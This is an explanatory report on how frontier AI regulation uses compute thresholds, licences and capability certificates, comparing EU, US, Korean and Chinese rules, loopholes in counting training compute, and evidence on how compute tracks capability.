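# Compute thresholds, licences and capability certificates for frontier AI

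## Why frontier AI rules use thresholds, licences and certificates

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Since 2023, governments and the companies that build these models have tried to govern them with three linked instruments. A threshold is a cutoff, often an amount of computing, that determines which models or companies a rule covers. A licence is permission that a company must get from an authority before it may train, use or release a model. A capability certificate is an assessor's signed statement of what a model can or cannot do and the evidence for it.

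### The regulator's problem

The harm that regulators want to prevent depends on what a model can do, and nobody can tell that from its design. A developer chooses the data, model size and training method, trains the model for weeks or months, and then tests it to find out what it can do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that tying scrutiny directly to dangerous capabilities would make more sense, but points out that people often learn of those capabilities only after training, or even after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "unexpected capabilities problem". Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but a particular skill can appear abruptly, and there are too many possible skills to test them all.

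One example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in controlled tests that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, whereas two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level exercises. If an official had asked before training, Anthropic could have honestly said that it was not building a hacking tool.

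The usual alternative is to punish harm after it happens, which works badly here because models are easy to copy and no authority can recall the copies once they are public. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up the trained model). According to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several public websites within a week.

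Developers also know far more about their models than regulators do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models, and least of all about models that a company uses only internally. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic published a chart of its models' progress that included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above the strongest one on sale.

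### A chain of four steps

A regulator who cannot observe capability in advance can still approach it in stages. A complete scheme has four:

1. A trigger selects models, using some fact that people can establish early and cheaply.
2. An assessment examines the selected models, mostly by testing them.
3. An attestation records the result in a statement that others can rely on.
4. A consequence follows: the developer may go ahead, must add safeguards, or must stop.

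A compute threshold is a trigger, because legal duties begin when the amount of computation used in training exceeds it. A certificate is an attestation. A licence is a consequence, because an authority grants, refuses or withdraws it based on what the assessors found. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability. It is used between attestation and consequence, when whoever makes the decision compares the recorded result with it.

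The later steps can happen without a regulator. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both tested Mythos Preview. Anthropic published its results in a system card, a developer's public report on a model's abilities and safety, which described a "striking leap" in scores over its previous best model. It then limited access to a group that included Apple, Google and Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before such a model became widely available. Anthropic wrote the main attestation and chose the consequence. Under a certificate scheme, an outside assessor would write the attestation. A licensing law would let an authority choose the consequence.

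The order of the steps follows a principle set out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Crude measures of risk should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator or running tests, while burdensome, lasting duties should wait for better measures. The paper therefore proposes using training compute as an "initial filter" and letting capability tests determine which safeguards a developer needs. Regulators in other fields do much the same. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks to society, because a platform of that size warrants scrutiny even without evidence that it is harmful.

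A weak step undermines the steps that follow. Nobody has to test a model that falls below the trigger, and an honest signature adds little if the test was poor. Testing is currently weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world.

### What training compute is

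Developers build a model in stages, and the stages matter for what a threshold counts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers shape the base model's skills and behaviour, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful and honest assistant among the things this stage teaches. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes computing, and it takes more when the model works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

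Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip speed is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in a week would take about 53,000 such chips, and more in practice, because chips seldom run at their rated speed.

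Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For pretraining, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of 6, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains, covers a forward and a backward pass. In the forward pass the model predicts the next token, which costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In the backward pass the training program works out how to adjust each parameter, which costs about four operations more.

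Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This model's training compute falls between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the two thresholds that recur in frontier AI law. The model closely resembles Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) puts Llama's pretraining data at about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula again gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵. Meta's own account, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵. A token count of 15.6 trillion would explain the difference, and an error of 5 per cent hardly matters when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

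Design choices can matter much more. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, the convention that *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows in its table of training budgets. If our example model activated only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, its training compute would drop to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds.

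Training compute is a practical trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data. It also rises with the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, using rental prices they called optimistic, that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms.

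Laboratories can easily measure their own compute, but they usually keep the figures secret, which limits the appeal of compute as a regulatory measure. On 4 December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company uses, and that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train (reported by IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

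The formula also leaves out everything after pretraining. In 2024 the omitted compute looked small. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning, a form of post-training, at around 1 per cent of pretraining compute in the usual case and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used.

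### Compute, capability and risk

Frontier AI rules can set thresholds for compute, capability or risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes the three and assigns each a different role.

| Threshold | Example | When people can measure it | Its job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Training takes more than 10²⁵ operations | Before training, by estimate | First filter for scrutiny |
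| Capability | The model can give workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | After training, by testing | Main trigger for stronger safeguards |
| Risk | The model raises the chance of a stated amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points | Only by modelling how people would use it; estimates are unreliable | Ideal standard; for now, a guide for setting capability thresholds |

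Each measure in the table is more directly related to harm than the one above it, but harder to take. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but both relationships are loose. Two models with identical capabilities can pose very different risks, depending on who can access them, how many of those people intend harm, and how well society has prepared.

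Other industries regulate risk directly. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues see advantages in doing the same for frontier AI. Measuring the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale, such as expected deaths or economic damage, would help direct safety effort to where it does the most good. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide, once a model is finished, that a risk above that limit is acceptable.

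They object to relying on risk thresholds now mainly because the risk estimates are not good enough. Aviation engineers have long records of flights and component failures, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. Companies held to a strict limit on an estimated number would also have a reason to produce low estimates, and somebody would still have to decide how much harm a model's benefits can justify. So they recommend an indirect route, in which a company or regulator first states how much risk is too much. It then maps how a model could cause that harm and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold used for day-to-day decisions.

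This division of labour seems sensible, but it only moves the uncertainty, because a capability threshold derived from a poor risk model is still a poor threshold. Koessler and colleagues thought that companies were mostly asking whether a capability could cause a catastrophe without asking how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict.

### Where the idea came from

The scheme took shape in July 2023 with "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", by Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. That October, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as the main existing paper proposing regulation of frontier AI. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and enforcement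 ranging from voluntary certification to licences for releasing and perhaps for developing a model. It treated licences with caution, as justified only for the highest-risk activities and possibly excessive for the systems of 2023. It tentatively suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which was probably more than any model had used by then and would cost roughly $100 million or more. Because better methods would produce more capability from the same number of operations each year, it also suggested lowering the threshold by formula as new models improved on standard tests, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

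Official thresholds followed within months. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, share safety test results and report how they protected the models' weights. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and requires its provider to test it and reduce the risks. Neither required a licence. President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025. By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

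## How laws define and count training compute

To apply a compute threshold, a company has to know which operations count, whether it is responsible for the model, when its duties begin and what they are. Legislators also have to decide who may change the threshold as training methods improve. The EU's AI Act covers these points most fully, because the European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, has published guidance on nearly all of them. US laws are shorter and have mostly used a threshold ten times higher.

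### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for "providers", the companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market under their own name. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must keep technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

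A model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is hard to establish early. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators therefore presume that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also sets a compute figure for the lower tier. A model counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The consultation draft had suggested 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because several of the small models that informed the draft came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did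 not think the Act should cover. The test is only indicative. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations exceeds the figure but is not general-purpose, because it can do only one kind of task.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Developers allocate chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵, the two weeks run from then, so the provider may notify the Commission before the model exists. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's life, because later training may push it over the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures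 and explains how it reached it.

A provider may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission then assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. In the Commission's view, a model that is safe only because of its safeguards still poses systemic risk, so safeguards do not help the provider's case. The provider must keep meeting its duties unless and until the Commission accepts its arguments, and must notify the Commission again if the facts change.

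This exception will probably become easier to use, because the 10²⁵ figure is fixed while "the most advanced models" keep improving. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports around 20 models above the figure at the end of 2024. As more models cross it, more of them will be well behind the leaders, and the Commission has said it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold.

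The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include benchmark results, autonomy, the tools a model can use, and whether it handles special kinds of data such as biological sequences. They also include reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

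Designation is the Act's main protection against a dangerous model trained with little compute. But the Commission must first find out about the model, and providers have no duty to notify the Commission of models below the threshold.

### Which operations count

The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) extends this to activities meant to improve the model before deployment. The Commission therefore tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. If a developer merges several models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those models or weights also counts.

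If a provider trains on synthetic data, meaning material that another model has written, and the data is not publicly accessible, it must count the operations used to generate that data, including any samples it discarded. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10²³ operations to write a trillion tokens. If the provider keeps one token in ten, producing a trillion usable tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is most of the way to the EU threshold before training on them begins.

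Providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody can reliably tell it from other public data;
- testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- research and failed experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- training a "parent" model used in distillation, the technique of teaching a smaller model from a larger one's outputs.

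The last exclusion is the most consequential, because the parent may have used far more compute than the model that learns from it.

A provider can reach its total in two ways. One is the approximation C ≈ 6ND, based on the model's size and the number of training tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the average share of that speed the chips achieve. Take 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 50 per cent of peak for 42 days:

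20,000 × (3.63 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That matches the total for the example model with 400 billion parameters, so that model would need roughly this cluster. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips run faster at lower precision, so a developer that switches to it will reach the threshold sooner and at lower cost.

The Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A provider whose true total is exactly 10²⁵ could therefore honestly report anything from about 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵. This margin is tolerable for a first filter but makes close cases hard to litigate.

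### Companies that modify someone else's model

The Commission treats a company that further trains an existing model as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not, which is a third of the relevant threshold in each case.

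The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third rule as a high bar that most developers will not reach, and says that a company above it only has to document its own changes. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the company must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk.

The one-third threshold for modified models may be too high. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reported in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that some institutions had fine-tuned openly available models and quickly and materially changed their capabilities, using modest data and far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the threshold in 2025 and called it "primarily forward-looking".

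Under the one-third rule, a model's cumulative compute can also pass the threshold without any company having to notify anyone. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold of 10²⁵. But the first company stayed below the threshold, and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so neither has to notify anyone under the indicative test. The Commission could still find that the second company's change was significant, or designate the model.

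### Models that never leave the company

The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, but some of the most capable models are not on any market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that two of the Act's articles exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer can therefore argue that a model used only by its own staff is still in research, however capable it is.

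The Commission accepts this only in part. Its guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that screens job applicants in Paris would probably count. One that engineers use to write software is harder to classify, because the company can call the work research and an official can reply that the company could not deliver its products without it.

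Both sides have support in the text. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that keeps a model to itself is not obviously supplying it to anyone. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The duty to notify can also begin before training ends, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

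The Commission's case seems strong for a model intended for release, since its guidelines address companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. The case is much weaker for a model that a company never plans to sell and uses only to develop other models.

### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes, have a model recalled and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect.

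*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission will use some of these powers. When the Commission evaluates a model, it may demand the same access as the provider's employees, including the weights and source code, and may tell the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. It may appoint outside experts after checking their links to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Although the AI Act does not require a licence, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings in urgent cases where it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

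The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the systemic-risk rules, including the 10²⁵ figure.

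The Commission can change that figure through a "delegated act", a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The change takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. This is much faster than passing a new law, though several generations of models can appear in the time it takes to draft, adopt and clear a change.

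### The American thresholds

Executive Order 14110 set thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for models in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a specialised biology model can be powerful, and possibly dangerous, with far less training than a chatbot. Both thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions. Pistillo and Villalobos found that this had not happened as of the end of 2024, and that no known model exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

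The order also set a reporting rule for data centres with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast internal networking (Harned, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*). At full speed, such a centre would need about 11.5 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Harned warned that developers were learning to spread training across several sites, which could keep each one below the hardware threshold. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, ending both the model and the hardware rules.

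California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He questioned whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation rather than on a system's actual risks.

He signed a lighter bill, SB 53, a year later. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, so the law can apply before release. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish information about each new frontier model when they release it. Those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and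 send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 therefore addresses internal models directly, which EU law does only by interpretation.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as an approach under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain the means to check. According to the paper, the choices California still has to make in implementing the law include which companies it should cover. The state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the compute threshold.

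California's legal definition of a "frontier model" already needs updating. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the definition excludes them, even though some advanced the frontier.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it. Its compute and revenue tests closely follow those in SB 53. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and sets higher fines for repeated violations. Illinois has also enacted a framework, which Singer and colleagues say was inspired by SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

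### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its implementing decree applies safety duties to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet tests of technical sophistication and potential impact. China's 2023 measures on generative AI contain no compute figure and apply to services offered to the public. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2024 proposal by Chinese legal scholars that would single out foundation models above "a certain level" of compute, parameters or use, without giving a number.

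| Rule | Compute threshold | Second test | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | None, but the provider can rebut and the Commission can designate models below the figure | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
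| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | None | Report training, safety tests and security to the government | None in the order itself | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties | Publish model information and a safety framework; report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
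| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | Advanced technology and significant potential impact | Manage risks over the system's life; monitor incidents | 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order | In force; fines suspended for at least a year |

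The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined $600 million in the EU, but $1 million for a violation in California.

### One model under each law

Take the model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A second company then trains it on another 2 trillion tokens, which adds

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

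or about 13 per cent of the original. The modified model has now had about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations of training.

| Rule | First company | Second company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Covered if it places the model on the EU market | Depends on whether it can find out the original compute |
| Order 14110, when in force | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered |
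| South Korea | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the EU rules, the second company's status depends, oddly, on whether it knows or can estimate the original model's training compute. If it knows the figure, the one-third test sets the threshold at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and its modification is well below that. If it cannot know or estimate the figure, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same modification makes the company the provider of a model with systemic risk. A developer can therefore impose duties on its customers by keeping its compute secret.

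If the first company had used 45 trillion tokens, its total would be 1.08 × 10²⁶, enough to meet the compute test in every row. The second company would probably not count as a frontier developer under California's SB 53. Its modified model would exceed 10²⁶ in total, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, and the second company used only 4.8 × 10²⁴.

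### Gaps and proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for ways a developer could gain capability without crossing a compute threshold. They wrote while Order 14110 was still in force and before the Commission published its guidelines. Later rules have closed some but not all of the gaps they found.

Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards a model's training compute, and SB 1047 would have counted it only if the original model was already over the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos thought counting all fine-tuning would be excessive, because it usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining and tens of thousands of modified models are in circulation. They proposed counting it once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original model's training compute.

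That percentage comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates compute to a model's error in predicting text. In the data they used, the error varied by about 1 per cent by chance, so they looked for a 2 per cent fall as a sign of real improvement. If error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, the compute must grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which Pistillo and Villalobos rounded up to 15. The calculation finds the smallest general improvement that a statistician could detect, not the smallest dangerous one. A narrow skill can improve greatly with much less training, and they cite a method that markedly improved performance using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pretraining compute. Their 15 per cent threshold is stricter than the EU's one-third test for modifiers, but no percentage will reliably catch targeted training that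 uses little compute. SB 53 and the EU's cumulative count avoid the problem for a company's own models by counting all fine-tuning.

A larger gap arises when developers reuse an existing model. In distillation and related techniques, a new model learns from an older one and can reach similar ability with as little as a tenth of the compute. If the older model is above the threshold and never goes on sale, its smaller successor may reach the market without the duties that would otherwise apply. Harned raised the same concern about the EU but noted that regulators there can consider capability as well as compute.

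Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. A law could cover the new model whenever the older one exceeds the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for models made this way, to 10²⁴ in the EU. The first is more precise because it does not depend on a rough average of how much compute the technique saves. It works best when one company owns both models, since a company that learns from a competitor's model through its public service may not know how much compute went into that model.

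The Commission excluded the training of parent models from a model's compute count, but left some room for argument about distillation. It treats anything a provider develops from a large pretraining run as part of the same model, and it mentioned distillation when explaining why it reads "model" broadly. A provider that distils its own model may therefore be unable to treat the result as a new one. By contrast, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

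Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and training it further, which uses 20 to 76 per cent less compute than training from scratch. To account for this, Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the thresholds by half or, more cautiously, by four-fifths. The EU's rule on existing weights already counts the compute from the original training, but it does not adjust for the saving.

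The last gap is compute used after training. A model that uses more operations per answer can perform like one trained with much more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, and that the substitution can go further in mathematics and coding. They propose converting the extra compute into its training equivalent and adding that to the total, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could count as one trained with 10²⁶.

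This would be difficult to administer. The same model can answer quickly for one customer and at length for another, so its legal status would depend on how people used it. A developer cannot determine that before training. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that hundreds of smaller models could reach the threshold in mathematics and coding, too many for a regulator to monitor easily. They thought the cost of each answer might discourage developers from relying on the technique, but models that reason at length before answering have since become common.

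An early draft of SB 1047 would have addressed all these gaps by covering any model whose developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well on standard tests as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A model that reached that level through distillation, better data or longer reasoning would have been covered regardless of its operation count. But companies would have been less certain whether the law applied to them, because they would have had to predict their models' test results. The legislature dropped the wording before it passed the bill.

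## How well training compute predicts capability

Compute thresholds rest on the empirical claim that models trained with more operations can generally do more. The evidence for this was good when legislators chose their thresholds in 2023 and 2024. It has weakened since, partly because developers get more capability from each operation and partly because they now also improve models in ways that barely affect the count of training operations.

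### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that compute was the best available way to pick out models for scrutiny. Besides the advantages already described, that developers can calculate it in advance and that a high threshold spares small firms, they argued that outsiders can check it and that it is hard to cheat. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning how the customer designed its model. With a given method, a developer that used less compute to stay under the threshold would get a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wants.

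They still wanted compute used only as a first filter, because they considered it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would accept precautionary safeguards at the threshold itself, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

### What scaling laws establish

The main evidence that compute tracks capability comes from scaling laws. Researchers train a series of models by the same method, from small to large, and measure each one's loss, a score of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The results fall close to a simple curve:

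L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. With b = 0.15, the exponent that Pistillo and Villalobos used, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 29 per cent, and a hundred times the compute roughly halves it. Small errors in counting compute therefore have little effect on the predicted loss. A 30 per cent error shifts it by only about 4 per cent.

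Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, though this relationship is less regular than the one between compute and loss. A larger problem is that the values of a and b depend on the training method and dataset. Better methods or cleaner data give a lower loss for the same compute. Scaling laws are therefore good evidence for comparing two models that one laboratory trained in the same way in the same year, but much weaker evidence for comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026. A fixed threshold treats those last two models alike if they were trained with the same amount of compute.

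The scaling laws that Heim and Koessler relied on also describe only pretraining, which is one reason they advised regulators not to count post-training compute. Their other reasons were that post-training used little compute and that developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep measuring it. The EU and California count it anyway. Their choice looks right because post-training has since grown too large to ignore, but scaling-law research still does not show how capability rises with the combined total of pretraining and post-training compute.

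### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose that a capability first appears in a model that took T operations to train. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute buys, then rises by a factor of e each year. (Here e is just the yearly gain, not the mathematical constant.) After t years, a developer can reach the same capability with

T / eᵗ

operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, what once took 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, about a year after the governor signed it. By then a developer could match a 10²⁶ model from the time of the signing with about a sixth of the compute, well below the Act's threshold.

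The result depends heavily on e, and estimates of e differ. To measure it, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published training recipes and public text collections typical of 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

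| Yearly gain | 10²⁶ after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9-fold | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |

The lower figure probably understates progress at the leading companies, because Patel and Han tested only pretraining and only published methods. But their largest models used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and they warn that cleaner data may help large models less than small ones. They also think the main achievement of model research was to make enormous training runs possible, which an efficiency figure does not measure.

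This uncertainty complicates lowering a threshold by formula, which Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023. After two years, the two estimates lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, as the EU's and California's do. Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the method. They consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. If a developer doesn't publish its methods, it may be the only one that knows how efficient they are.

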